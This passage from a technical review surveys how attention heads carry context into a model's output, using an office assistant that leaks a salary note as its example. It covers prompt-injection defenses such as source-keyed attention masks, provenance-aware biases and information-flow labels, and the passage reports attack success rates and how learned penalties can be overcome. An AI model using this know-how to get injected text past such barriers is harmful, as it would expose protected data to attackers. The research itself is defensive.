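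Liu and Chu also found that, without any context, the six models answered 77.5% of the questions correctly on average. Adding a factual but unhelpful sentence cut this to 60.7%, and switching off the shared heads raised it to 64.5%. So halving entrainment recovered less than a quarter of the lost accuracy. Models trained to follow instructions recovered a much larger share. The instruction-tuned Llama, for example, rose from 77.7% to 82.2%, close to its 82.8% without context. With no distracting sentence, switching off the heads lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points on average, though the base version of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, lost 8.7.

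Larger models repeated the context less. Putting an opinion statement in the context raised its log-probability by 3.91 per token in the smallest Qwen3 model tested (0.6 billion parameters) and by 3.35 in the largest (32 billion). The same statements also raised the log-probability of opinions that neither appeared in the prompt nor addressed the question, but this rise grew with model size, from roughly 0.4 to 0.6 in the smallest models of each family to roughly 0.8 to 1.0 in the largest. Liu and Chu suggest that larger models are better at picking up topic and style from the context. This resembles semantic leakage, in which irrelevant prompt content influences the themes of an output, and which can also increase with model size. The searches for entrainment heads targeted repeated words and sentences, so there is little reason to expect them to find everything that carries a theme.

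Even verbatim entrainment doesn't always fall with model size. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured the next-token effect in Cerebras-GPT models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. As the models grew, a false statement raised a distractor's logit by less (2.30, down from 9.69), but a random token raised it by more (1.97, up from 0.82). Pythia models showed the same two trends. Liu and Chu instead found that the effect of false statements increased slightly with size, perhaps because they scored a whole sentence rather than the next token. An arbitrary project code or salary figure is probably closer to a random token than to a false statement that a larger model can recognize and reject.

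### Different questions, different heads

A company using this method would have to know which heads to switch off before the leak occurred, and the heads depend on the question. Niu and colleagues' searches over 15 relations found between 30 heads (for the language of a country) and 110 (for the maker of a product). The country–capital heads worked well on a closely related question, the largest city of a country. Switching them off widened the gap between the correct answer's logit and the distractor's from 8.68 to 13.27, almost as much as switching off that relation's own heads did. For the headquarters of a company, switching off the country–capital heads widened the gap only from 3.94 to 6.81, while switching off the relation's own heads widened it to 14.68.

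The set isn't unique for a single relation either. Niu and colleagues repeated the country–capital search five times and got sets of 60 to 96 heads. Any two sets shared between 32% and 55% of their combined heads. Random sets would have shared only about 3% to 5%, so the search isn't picking heads at random. But the variation suggests that several groups of heads can do similar work. Niu and colleagues connect it to earlier findings that backup components can take over when researchers disable a circuit. Even a successful search may therefore not have found every route through a barrier.

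Searching for heads across a mixture of relations helps somewhat. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) used this approach to find sets of heads. Intervening on these sets reduced entrainment by factual distractors and damaged ordinary fact completion less than intervening on a set found for one narrow type of relation. Like the shared heads of Liu and Chu, these sets make the idea more practical because an operator could choose them once instead of for every question.

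A different definition of the unwanted influence leads to different heads. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) ranks heads by their part in what it calls intrusion, the harm done by context that provides no evidence about the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 20 intrusion heads include none of the 36 country–capital heads, so switching off the 36 would leave all 20 running. The lack of overlap is not surprising in itself, since random selection would give an average overlap of only 0.7 heads. Of the 20 intrusion heads, 17 are in the last third of the network, compared with 3 of the 36 country–capital heads.

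The searches also require someone to specify a wrong answer, the distractor, for every training example, because the loss function contains the distractor's logit. The office assistant's operator could write examples in which "spring" is wrong and "March" is right. It would be much harder to write them for a change of tone, or for a fact in the note that nobody realized was sensitive.

### Memory heads and context heads

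The idea of controlling a model's use of context by removing heads predates the work on entrainment. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied prompts that contradict what a model learned in training, such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" They identified memory heads, which favor "Paris", and context heads, which favor "Rome", and proposed that the two groups may be mutually exclusive during such conflicts.

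Jin and colleagues found these heads with a form of activation patching. They replaced the false city with a meaningless token, recorded each head's output, and inserted one head's output at a time into the original run while holding the other heads fixed. They scored each head by its effect on the two answers, then removed the heads that worked against the desired source. Across eight models, removing context heads raised the share of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the share of answers from the context from 50.3% to 88.8%. Removing heads chosen on questions about capitals also worked on questions about languages, countries and continents, though the gains were sometimes smaller. Jin and colleagues cautioned that the heads might have other functions and that they had not examined how removal affected the models' other abilities.

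Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the division isn't clean, so an operator who switches off the context heads can't be sure what will be lost. Working mainly with Gemma-2b, they compared a one-sentence contradiction with a coherent paragraph arguing for the same false answer. Of the four heads with the largest effects in the one-sentence case, two had the opposite effect with the paragraph. Switching off one of these two raised the probability of the false answer by 0.13 after the sentence and lowered it by 0.17 after the paragraph.

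Switching off more heads could also help less. With the paragraph in the prompt, Gemma-2b gave the true answer a probability of 0.03. Switching off the head whose loss helped most raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24. Switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14, although each of the ten had helped when switched off alone.

Li and colleagues explain this with a two-layer transformer that has one head in each layer. The first head marks which word came before each position. The second uses those marks to copy from the context, but it also recalls facts from training. A researcher who tests the heads one at a time could classify both as context heads. But when the first head is off, the second has no marks to use and recalls facts instead. Switching off both heads removes the true answer along with the false one. A head's function therefore depends on what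 earlier heads have written to the residual stream.

Their own method, JuICE, runs the model twice. The first run records the outputs of a few selected heads without changing them. The second run adds scaled copies of those outputs back to the same heads, using a negative scale to cancel a head's contribution where needed. On average across six types of fact, Llama-2-7B gave the true answer only 0.2% of the time after a misleading paragraph. Jin and colleagues' removal method raised this to 54.5%, and JuICE raised it to 83.0%, about the same as the model's accuracy with no misleading text. This is good evidence that intervening on a few heads can nearly eliminate a context's effect on an answer. But these interventions make the model answer as though it had no context, which would leave the office assistant with no way to know about March.

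How often a model answers from memory rather than context also depends on details irrelevant to which source deserves trust. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models in *Memory vs. Context?*. In Qwen3-14B, replacing a question beginning "What is the capital of" with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of answers from memory by 95 percentage points. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers from context from 29% to 93%. Fouilhé and colleagues did not intervene on heads, but shifts this large suggest that heads selected with one form of question may not be the right ones for another.

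### Whether a needed fact would survive

The office assistant has to find "March" in the same prompt that contains "spring", and it can't rely on training for either. Niu and colleagues don't test this case. Their factual questions test what the model learned in training. Their spelling and translation tests have the model infer a task from examples in the prompt, but the answer isn't among those examples. Liu and Chu state that the context is never the correct answer in their experiments, and their accuracy check also uses facts from training.

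The search procedures don't protect such a fact. Liu and Chu's loss includes a term that keeps the model's predictions close to normal, but it applies only when the prompt has no context. When there is context, both searches reward a model for becoming less likely to write what the context contains. If a head copied "spring" from the note and "March" from the memo, the searches would count both copies against it equally, because entrainment raises the probability of any word in the context, including "March".

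Some evidence suggests that intrusion and useful retrieval share heads. *The Intrusion Pathway* also ranked heads by how strongly they attend to a needed answer in the context and write it towards the output. In five models, the top 20 heads for this retrieval shared 3 to 6 heads with the top 20 for intrusion. Two random sets of 20 heads out of 1,024 would share about 0.4 heads on average. Removing the retrieval heads destroys a model's ability to fetch facts from its context. A careful choice of which heads to switch off might spare most of them, but switching off all 20 intrusion heads would remove some.

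*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing the trade-off directly. It compared seven methods for controlling how models use context, including Jin and colleagues' removal of heads, on relevant, contradictory and irrelevant passages. Removing memory heads made models follow contradictory passages more often but made them worse at ignoring irrelevant ones. It produced near-perfect scores on artificial one-sentence contradictions but no comparable gain on more realistic questions. On the two realistic datasets, every method's overall gain was close to zero. Each prompt contained only one passage, so the benchmark did not test whether a model could use one document while ignoring another in the same prompt.

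Switching off the heads that a search finds can also remove helpful influence. For the prompt "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B's top predictions included "love" and "football". When Niu and colleagues first added a statement that the primary language in Russia is Russian, the top predictions changed to "Spanish" and related words. Across questions about national languages, related sentences like this raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.23 to 0.56, although they named the wrong language. The sentences showed what kind of answer was wanted. In the office, an old memo about another project could help in the same way, by showing that dates usually refer to months, not seasons. An operator would want to keep the old memo's helpful influence and block the salary note's influence, but switching off a head disables it for both.

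A more precise intervention blocks a head's access to particular text instead of silencing the whole head. While tracing how answers reach the last position, Jin and colleagues zeroed the attention weights from that position to the false city, in every head across several neighboring layers. This made answers from memory more likely, and the heads could still attend to everything else. The method requires knowing where the unwanted text is, but not which heads would have carried it.

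## The case for a barrier keyed to where text came from

The software that assembles the office assistant's prompt has the position of the salary note, so it can label the note's tokens by source and use a hard mask to stop the rest of the prompt from attending to them. The proof that learned barriers leak does not apply to such a mask. The mask also doesn't depend on how similar the note is to the memo, so a close paraphrase is no harder to block than an unrelated file.

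### Why the label has to come from outside the text

A model could try to infer each passage's source from its wording, but anyone who can write into the context can imitate that wording. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) presents this as a theorem: if a system tells commands from data using only the tokens and the model's own computation, an attacker can forge the difference. Even without an attacker, an email that quotes the salary note under the heading "project memo" already looks like a memo.

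Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put a number on the problem. Suppose a classifier sees one internal vector and has to decide whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, when each is equally likely. Its lowest possible error rate is

error = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of vectors. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Even a distance of 0.98 leaves an error rate of 1%. At the first layer some overlap is certain, because "spring" has the same embedding in every document. For deeper layers, where context has changed the vectors, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and don't prove it, so a trained model might separate its sources better than the theorem suggests. They exempt hard masks from the result, because a mask doesn't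 have to recover the source from the vectors.

### Why a complete mask leaks nothing

The proof compares the two runs in the definition of noninterference, one with the salary note in the protected span and one with other text of the same length. In both runs, the mask sets the attention score to minus infinity whenever a position outside the span would attend to a position inside it. The proof has to show that every vector outside the span is identical in the two runs.

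1. Before the first layer, each vector depends only on its own token and position. The tokens outside the span are the same in both runs, so their vectors match.
2. Suppose the outside vectors still match on entering some layer, and take any outside position *i*. Its query matches, because the head computes it from the vector at *i*. The keys and values of the other outside positions match for the same reason.
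3. Each token in the span contributes exp(−∞) = 0 to the softmax. The output of any head at position *i* is therefore

   output(i) = Σⱼ exp(score(i, j)) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(score(i, j))

   where *j* runs only over outside positions up to *i*. Every quantity in this formula matches, so the output does too.
4. The layer adds the heads' outputs to the residual stream and applies the feed-forward network, which reads only the vector at *i*. The outside vectors therefore still match on leaving the layer.

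Applying steps 2 to 4 to each layer in turn shows that the logits at the last position match in both runs. The model therefore picks the same next token, provided that any sampling uses the same random numbers. That token joins the text outside the span, and the same argument applies to the next one. The assistant therefore gives the same answer whether the note contains "spring" or "autumn". The note's own tokens can still attend to the memo, because the barrier only has to block the flow out of the span.

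*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result and checks it in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. The result is that a small change to one passage can affect a later position only along a chain of attention that starts by reading the passage. A token enters an attention head through its key and value, and the effect of a small change to either is proportional to the attention weight the token receives. The comparison of two runs also covers large changes, because the mask keeps the attention weight on the span at zero whatever the span contains.

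The proof fails if the mask misses any layer or head, or if it takes effect only after the model has read the prompt, because information from the note can then travel through permitted positions. The proof also requires that the span keep the same length and position, and that attention be the only channel between positions, which isn't true of models with recurrent layers.

Finally, the computation has to be deterministic. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and rounding can then change the last digits for reasons unrelated to the note. Russinovich verified an exact mask on ten models of many architectures, so these conditions can be met in practice.

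### Contextual Integrity Verification

In August 2025, Gupta proposed a system based on this principle, Contextual Integrity Verification (CIV). It ranks sources by trust, with the system prompt at the top, followed by the user, tools, documents and web pages. Software splits the prompt by source and gives each token a trust level, which the system stores in the KV cache beside the keys and values. Each token also gets a signature, computed with a secret key from the token, its level and its position. If anyone changes the token or its level, the signature no longer matches and the system stops the request. Levels and signatures take 33 bytes per token, or about 1 MB for a context of 32,768 tokens.

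Before each softmax, CIV sets the attention score to minus infinity wherever a token would read from a less trusted one. The mask is the same in every head, and the model needs no retraining. Gupta proves by the same kind of induction that less trusted tokens can't affect the final vectors of more trusted ones.

However, the mask printed in the paper reverses the rule the theorem requires, which is that a user's tokens can't attend to a web page. The printed formula blocks a position from attending to text more trusted than itself, so the web page can't attend to the user's question, but the question can attend to a web page that comes before it. This could help keep a secret system prompt away from less trusted positions, which is another of Gupta's aims, but it would not stop an injected instruction from reaching a trusted position. Gupta also describes replacing the "20 decoder layers"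 of Llama-3-8B, which has 32. If the other 12 ran without the mask, the induction would fail at those layers.

The reported test results are nonetheless very good. Without a defense, 54% of one set of 100 attack prompts succeeded, as did 48% of another set of 246, but none succeeded against CIV. Rebuff, the strongest of the three existing defenses compared, let through 16% and 17% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 63% of harmless requests. However, zero successes in 346 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.9%, and the prompts came from fixed collections, not from attackers who had studied CIV.

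On ten types of harmless task, CIV blocked nothing, and 93.1% of its output tokens matched those of the undefended model. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, changed by less than 0.01%. Response time rose from about 4.4 to 9.2 seconds, which Gupta attributes to unoptimized cryptographic code.

Gupta also removed or changed parts of the system one at a time.

| Version of CIV | Attacks that succeeded | Output tokens matching the undefended model |
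|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0% | 93.1% |
| Without an optional step that damps updates where the mask hides trusted text | 0% | 94.0% |
| Finite penalty in place of the hard mask | 1.2% | 95.0% |
| Generated text does not inherit trust levels | 3.2% | 93.5% |
| Labels without signatures | 7.1% | 93.0% |
| No trust levels in the KV cache | 9.4% | 92.8% |

The finite penalty and the hard mask differ by only three or four prompts. Failures in handling the labels mattered more, at least on these attacks. These results do not directly test noninterference.

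CIV as described also wouldn't separate the memo from the salary note. Both are company documents, so they have the same trust level. Gupta leaves attacks between sources at the same level to future work. The office assistant would need a label for each document and a rule for which documents may be used to answer which questions.

### A penalty in place of a cut

*Origin Is All You Need* proposes Provenance-Aware Transformers, which use the source label in a softer way. The four labels stand for the operator's instructions, the model's own output, the user's text (with any other permitted content), and untrusted external text. The attention score becomes

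score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + B(source of i, source of j)

where B is a four-by-four table of learned numbers, shared by all heads and layers. Two entries start at a large negative value, those for the model's output and the user's text reading untrusted text. The other entries start at zero. The operator's instructions get no penalty because the design assumes they come first, where the causal mask already prevents them from reading anything later. If an application added an operator's reminder after an untrusted document, the reminder could read the document without a penalty and the answer could read the reminder.

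The design also adds a learned source vector to each token's embedding, so information about the source is present from the first layer. Training has two stages. The first uses about 105,000 general examples to teach the model what the labels mean while preserving its ordinary abilities. The second uses 60,200 examples, with and without injected instructions, to teach it to ignore untrusted text.

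A bias of −10 multiplies a token's term in the softmax by exp(−10), or about 0.00005. In the office prompt with 1,000 unrelated tokens, it would cut the weight on the note's "spring" from 0.09 to about 0.000005. But the score also depends on the note's wording, so if a reworded note scored 10 points higher, the weight would return to 0.09.

Most heads probably can't produce a jump that large, judging by the spreads that Veličković and colleagues measured in Gemma 2B. Still, a head that gives one text a small weight may give another a large one. Xu and colleagues construct a head that gives a passage a weight of about two billionths, but changing the passage moves nearly all the attention onto it and reverses the output. Similarly, *Cordon-MAS* (2026) argues that teaching a model to discount suspicious text doesn't eliminate the text's influence.

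In practice, the penalty stopped nearly all of the attacks in the tests. The table gives the share of injected instructions that Llama-3-8B followed.

| Version of the model | Test resembling the training data | PI-Attack | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.5% | 21.3% | 24.1% | 17.2% |
| Fine-tuned without the source components | 0.8% | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Provenance-Aware | 0.7% | 0.03% | 0% | 0% |
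| Provenance-Aware, with the attention bias set to zero after training | 72.0% | 77.8% | 89.7% | 67.6% |

Fine-tuning alone was enough to protect against attacks like those in training, and the source labels helped mostly against unfamiliar ones. The last row shows that most of the protection came from the attention bias. Without it, the fine-tuned model was far more vulnerable than the original, presumably because it had learned during training to rely on the bias.

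GCG, an attack that optimizes a string of text using the model's own weights, succeeded 50.7% of the time against the original model, 3.2% after fine-tuning alone, and 1.4% with the source components. On 805 open-ended requests, a judge model preferred the Provenance-Aware Llama's answers to the original's 48.8% of the time, after correction for length, compared with 60.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and 42.7% for Mistral-7B. These results show that general ability largely survived, but the requests don't test whether the model can answer from a document labeled untrusted.

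The training examples also have unusually precise labels. Each injected instruction sits inside a permitted passage, and only the instruction is labeled untrusted. A real application wouldn't know where in a web page an attacker's sentence begins, so it would have to label the whole page. The design would then suppress the page's useful facts along with the attack, as *Origin Is All You Need* acknowledges.

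### When useful and harmful text have the same label

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, tested that more realistic case. Their agents ran on the open model GPT-OSS-20B and had to use tool output to complete tasks. The software labeled all of that output untrusted, whether or not it contained an attack. In one experiment, they applied the same penalty to untrusted text in every head. The table's left column gives the factor by which each penalty multiplies an untrusted token's softmax term, relative to trusted text. The other columns cover two sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

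| Factor on untrusted text | AgentDojo tasks completed under attack | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn tasks completed under attack | AgentDyn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 60.8% | 11.1% | 50.5% | 24.3% |
| 0.09 | 50.8% | 1.5% | 31.6% | 5.0% |
| 0.04 | 22.6% | under 0.4% | 2.7% | under 0.4% |

The agents needed facts from the same tool output that contained the attacks, so a penalty strong enough to stop nearly all the attacks also stopped most of the work. A hard mask, the limit of increasing the penalty, would block every attack in the tool output, but the agent could not use anything its tools had found.

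Shilov and colleagues' own method gives each head a separate learned penalty for each pairing of labels, or 46,080 penalties in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. With one version, the model completed 59.6% of the AgentDojo tasks under attack, and 1.1% of the attacks succeeded. After training, most heads attended less to untrusted text, but a minority attended more to it. This fits the idea that some heads can stop picking up instructions from a web page while others continue to retrieve facts from it.

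But learned penalties are still finite. An attacker with access to the model's weights reached a 50% success rate, though this took about three times as much computation as against the undefended model. Separate penalties also wouldn't help with the salary note, because the note's "spring" is a fact, and this method leaves open the heads that fetch facts.

A hard mask either shows or hides a whole span from any one reading position. Different positions can have different permissions, so the salary note could be visible from a payroll question but hidden from a project question. But suppose the memo gave no date, and the company allowed the assistant to use the note's date, "spring", but not its salary figure, $142,000. A mask that revealed the note to supply the date would also reveal the salary.

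Smaller labeled spans would help in this case, partly by luck, because "spring" comes before "$142,000" in the note and the causal mask keeps the salary out of the vectors at "spring". If the salary had come first, those vectors could already contain information about it, and the system would need another mask inside the note. Someone would also have to decide which words reveal the salary, a judgment about content that source labels were supposed to avoid.

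Pant and colleagues reject a ban on all influence from untrusted text because it would rule out ordinary question answering. Under their standard, the meaning of such text may affect decisions like whether to call a tool, but its encoding may not. This would let a hiring assistant read a CV, but a system can enforce the standard only by recognizing when two texts mean the same thing.

### Text written after reading the span

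Suppose the assistant is allowed to read the salary note to answer a payroll question, and it writes, "Keller's pay goes up with the new role." This sentence is outside the note's span but contains information from it. If the model can read the sentence when answering a later project question, the mask around the note no longer protects that information. The new sentence therefore has to inherit the note's label. In CIV, generated text takes the lowest trust level of anything that came before it. For secrecy, the equivalent rule makes new text at least as confidential as the most confidential text the model read.

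*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls tracking labels through a language model an open problem. It argues that, for now, a system can only assume that an output carries the labels of all its inputs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, an agent that attaches labels to messages, tool calls and results, and checks them against a policy before any consequential action. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in its benchmark. It also completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent when running on GPT-4o with those checks on. So inherited labels can be practical when the policy fits the task.

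Over a long task, however, labels accumulate on text that contains nothing sensitive, a problem called label creep. Xu and colleagues examined calls to language models from 2,103 groups of open-source repositories and found that 12% to 14% of the pieces of text that programs inserted into prompts had no visible effect on the output. Under the conservative rule, the output still inherits their labels, and so does everything the program later derives from it.

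Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how sensitive labels spread through teams of agents. Some tool calls in each task introduced a label, and any agent that received it kept it. They measured the share of calls that either introduced the label or were made by an agent that already had it. When 4 of 20 calls were sensitive, sending all messages through a central agent made this share about 5 percentage points higher than letting agents that needed each other's results communicate directly. Using more agents lowered the share, as did giving the sensitive tools to particular agents, but labels still spread even with ideal connections. The simulation ran no language models and counted labeled calls rather than failed tasks, so it is better evidence of how labels spread than of how much useful work a company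 would lose.

A system can limit the spread by removing labels that an output doesn't need, but deciding which ones to remove brings back uncertainty. Xu and colleagues' tool, Sightline, records how strongly each head attends to each input as the model generates its output. A trained classifier then estimates which inputs the output depended on. When set to miss about 1% of the inputs that mattered, it removed between 44% and 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. That miss rate may be acceptable for routine work, but the system loses the guarantee that the mask provided.

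### When the label is wrong

A signature can reveal that someone changed a label, but not that the label was wrong from the start. If an employee pastes the salary note into the project memo, the software gives the combined text the memo's label and signs it. The mask then works as designed and lets the assistant read the salary. Shilov and colleagues similarly note that their method enforces a boundary between trusted and untrusted sources but does not decide which sources are trusted.

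Applications can also lose source information before they build the prompt. If a search tool returns the memo and the note as one block of text, the application can record only that the block came from the search tool. Unless the tool reports where each document begins and ends, the mask has to block both or neither.

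## Whether copying by word and copying by meaning can be blocked separately

A source label can't help when an application has lost track of where each passage came from, so controlling the attention heads is one of the few options left. The salary note can leak word for word, as when the office assistant repeats "$142,000", or through its meaning, as when the assistant writes that the migration should finish "around April". If different heads handled these two kinds of copying, an operator could switch off one and keep the other.

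### From exact repeats to similar meanings

An induction head, which continues repeated patterns, depends on a second head in an earlier layer. The earlier head writes into each position a trace of the token before it. In the memo's phrase "Keller takes it over", the position of "takes" then holds a trace of "Keller". When "Keller" appears again later in the prompt, the induction head looks for positions that hold a trace of "Keller", finds "takes", and makes that word more likely to come next. In symbols, the rule is

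A B … A → B

The rule works for any two tokens, so researchers have a simple test for it. They show a model the same random sequence twice and check whether, during the repeat, a head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's probability.

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that larger models apply the same rule to things that are merely similar:

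A* B* … A → B

A fuzzy induction head completes the pattern A* B* … A with B, where A* resembles A and B* resembles B. If earlier layers give "billing migration" and "billing changeover" similar vectors, a head that matches vectors will treat one as a repeat of the other. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reported a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that attended to corresponding words across English, French and German. Given lines of text built from four templates, another head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. Both heads also copied random sequences, which is the strict test for an induction head. But these were a few chosen examples, and the evidence for the paper's broader claim, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, was correlational.

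Later work supports the idea that heads copy meaning, but finds that ordinary induction heads matter less. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact summary of the task that a prompt demonstrates. To find function-vector heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task, insert the average into prompts with scrambled answers, and measure how much this helps the model recover the right answer. Yin and Steinhardt gave 12 models ten worked examples of a task and then a new case. Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads, as long as the top function-vector heads were left in place.

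The two studies measured different things. Olsson and colleagues tracked how much a model's predictions improve between the 50th and 500th token of a text, and much of that improvement comes from repeated phrases. Yin and Steinhardt also found that some function-vector heads behaved like induction heads early in training, so the simpler induction mechanism may help a model learn the more abstract function-vector one.

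It doesn't seem to be essential, though. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text. For one of them, they ignored errors on the 31.7% of tokens that an earlier repeat made predictable. Little in that model's training rewarded copying, and its accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences ended up 66% below the ordinary model's. Ignoring errors on the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying in the first 5,000 training steps.

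Both models then attempted 34 tasks that call for a new answer, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing examples of other countries with their capitals. The model with weak copying was right 19.5% of the time and the ordinary one 20.6%. When the examples never contained the right answer, the model with weak copying scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. These are low scores from small models, but they suggest that an operator could train a model to repeat its context much less without reducing its ability to use what the context means.

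### Two routes for copying a word

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) used activation patching to find separate heads for copying by word and copying by meaning. They call these token induction heads and concept induction heads.

Take the word "waxwing", which a model may split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The first prompt contains a run of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then repeats the run and stops after the "w". In the second prompt, different random tokens replace the first half, so the model has no earlier "waxwing" to copy. Feucht and colleagues took one head's output from the first prompt, at the last random token before the second "w", and inserted it at the same place in the second prompt. They then measured the change in the probability of "ax":

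concept score = average of P("ax" with the head's output inserted) − P("ax" without it)

The head's output enters the model one position before "w", so "ax" is two tokens ahead. A head that copies one token at a time could make only "w" more likely, so one that also raises the probability of "ax" must be carrying more of the word. The average covers 1,024 names and other terms. The token score replaces the word with random tokens and measures the change in the probability of the next token.

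Few heads scored highly on both measures. Feucht and colleagues also looked for heads that raised the probability of a random token two places ahead. The largest effects were at most a third as large as the largest effects for real names, so the concept heads don't simply copy several tokens at once.

The two types of head also attend to different places. When Llama-2-7B is about to copy "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads to "ane". The last token is useful because, under the causal mask, it is the only one of the three that can attend to the whole word. If a barrier deleted the keys and values for the first half of a sensitive name after the model had processed the prompt, the concept heads could still retrieve the whole name from its last token.

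Feucht and colleagues then disabled each group by replacing its heads' outputs with their averages. The models had to read a numbered list of ten words and produce a matching list. With the token heads disabled, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy lists of nonsense tokens, but it could still translate words into English and supply synonyms and antonyms. Disabling the concept heads had the opposite effect. The model could still copy ordinary English words with either group disabled, since both groups can do it.

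Concept heads carry meaning in a form that doesn't depend on the language. Feucht and colleagues recorded the outputs of the top 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7B translated a word from Spanish to Italian. When they inserted those outputs into a prompt that asked for a Japanese word to be translated into Chinese, the model gave the Chinese translation of the Spanish word instead.

The separation varies between models. Llama-3-8B behaved much like Llama-2-7B. In OLMo-2-7B, disabling concept heads also impaired the copying of nonsense. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling token heads also impaired translation and synonym tasks. Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that its two groups of heads may not have fully separated.

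### What a block on exact copying lets through

Feucht and colleagues also asked Llama-2-7B to copy a long literary sentence after disabling the 32 of its 1,024 heads with the highest token scores. The model paraphrased the sentence, keeping most of the meaning but changing "in many cases" to "many times", dropping "not without pleasure" and moving a phrase. Llama-3-8B, given a short Python loop to copy, wrote a one-line expression that does the same thing.

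If an operator disabled token heads to stop the office assistant from quoting the salary note, the assistant could therefore reword the note instead. It might even copy "spring" exactly, because it could still copy ordinary words. Similarly, a filter that searches the output for phrases from the note would catch "$142,000" but miss "a little over $140,000".

Disabling token heads should work better on passwords and account numbers, which have almost no meaning for a concept head to copy. The model's failure to copy nonsense with its token heads disabled supports this, though the experiment didn't include secrets or measure whether traces of the text still reached the output. Disabling these heads would also prevent an assistant from copying account numbers it is allowed to share.

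Disabling the concept heads would be a worse choice for the office. The assistant could still copy "$142,000" word for word, but it could have trouble answering who is "in charge of" the migration. The memo says that Keller "takes it over", so the assistant needs to recognize that the two phrases mean the same thing.

The two kinds of information also occupy different directions in a model's vectors. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) summed the OV matrices of Llama-2-7B's top 80 concept heads and multiplied word vectors by the result. They checked whether Athens − Greece + China landed closest to Beijing. Accuracy on such analogies was 80%, compared with 47% for the original vectors. A matrix built from the token heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding". Keeping only 256 of the 4,096 directions in these matrices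 did not hurt performance.

In principle, a barrier could use this to delete the directions that hold meaning and keep those that hold spelling, or the reverse. But the memo's meaning lies in the same directions as the note's, so the barrier would have to delete them only at the note's positions, and those positions would have to be known.

### Retrieval heads

The experiments on lists and repeated sentences use short prompts that contain little except the text to copy. An assistant more often has to find one fact in a long document. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, studied this with the "needle in a haystack" test, which hides a sentence (the needle) in thousands of tokens of unrelated text and asks about it. A head counts as copying a needle token when the model is generating that token and the head gives its highest attention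 weight to the same token in the needle. The retrieval score is then

retrieval score = number of needle tokens the head copies / number of tokens in the needle

Wu and colleagues call a head a retrieval head if its average score is above 0.1. In every model they tested, only about 3% to 6% of heads qualified. Disabling the top 20 retrieval heads in a long-context version of Llama-2-7B cut accuracy on the test to 63.6%, compared with 94.7% after disabling 20 random heads. Across three models, disabling more than 50 retrieval heads brought accuracy below 50%.

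The effect also appeared with realistic questions about recent news articles. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, disabling 100 retrieval heads reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones to 32.3 out of 100, while disabling random heads left it at about 56. On the MMLU exam, which mostly tests stored knowledge, accuracy stayed between 54% and 57.2% whichever heads were disabled, as long as the model answered directly.

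Step-by-step reasoning was much more fragile. On grade-school math problems, disabling 100 retrieval heads cut accuracy from 45.1% to 2.0%, while disabling 100 random heads cut it to 21.3%. A model that reasons in writing has to keep reading the question and its own earlier steps, so disabling retrieval heads damages its reasoning as well as its access to documents.

A model without its retrieval heads may also give a wrong answer instead of saying that it can't find the right one. In one test, the needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. With the heads disabled, the model fluently recommended the Golden Gate Bridge. The office assistant might invent a month for the migration, and its user couldn't tell that a barrier was the cause.

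Any fixed list of retrieval heads is incomplete. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same copying criterion to each generated token separately. Llama-3.1-8B used about 13 retrieval heads per token on average, but the set changed considerably between tokens, and 238 of the model's 1,024 heads took part at some point. Disabling the heads active at each token did much more damage than disabling the same number from a fixed list. When Lin and colleagues disabled some of the active heads, others partly took over, including several from the model's usual top 20, but accuracy still fell to zero once they had disabled 20.

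### Heads that read one word and write another

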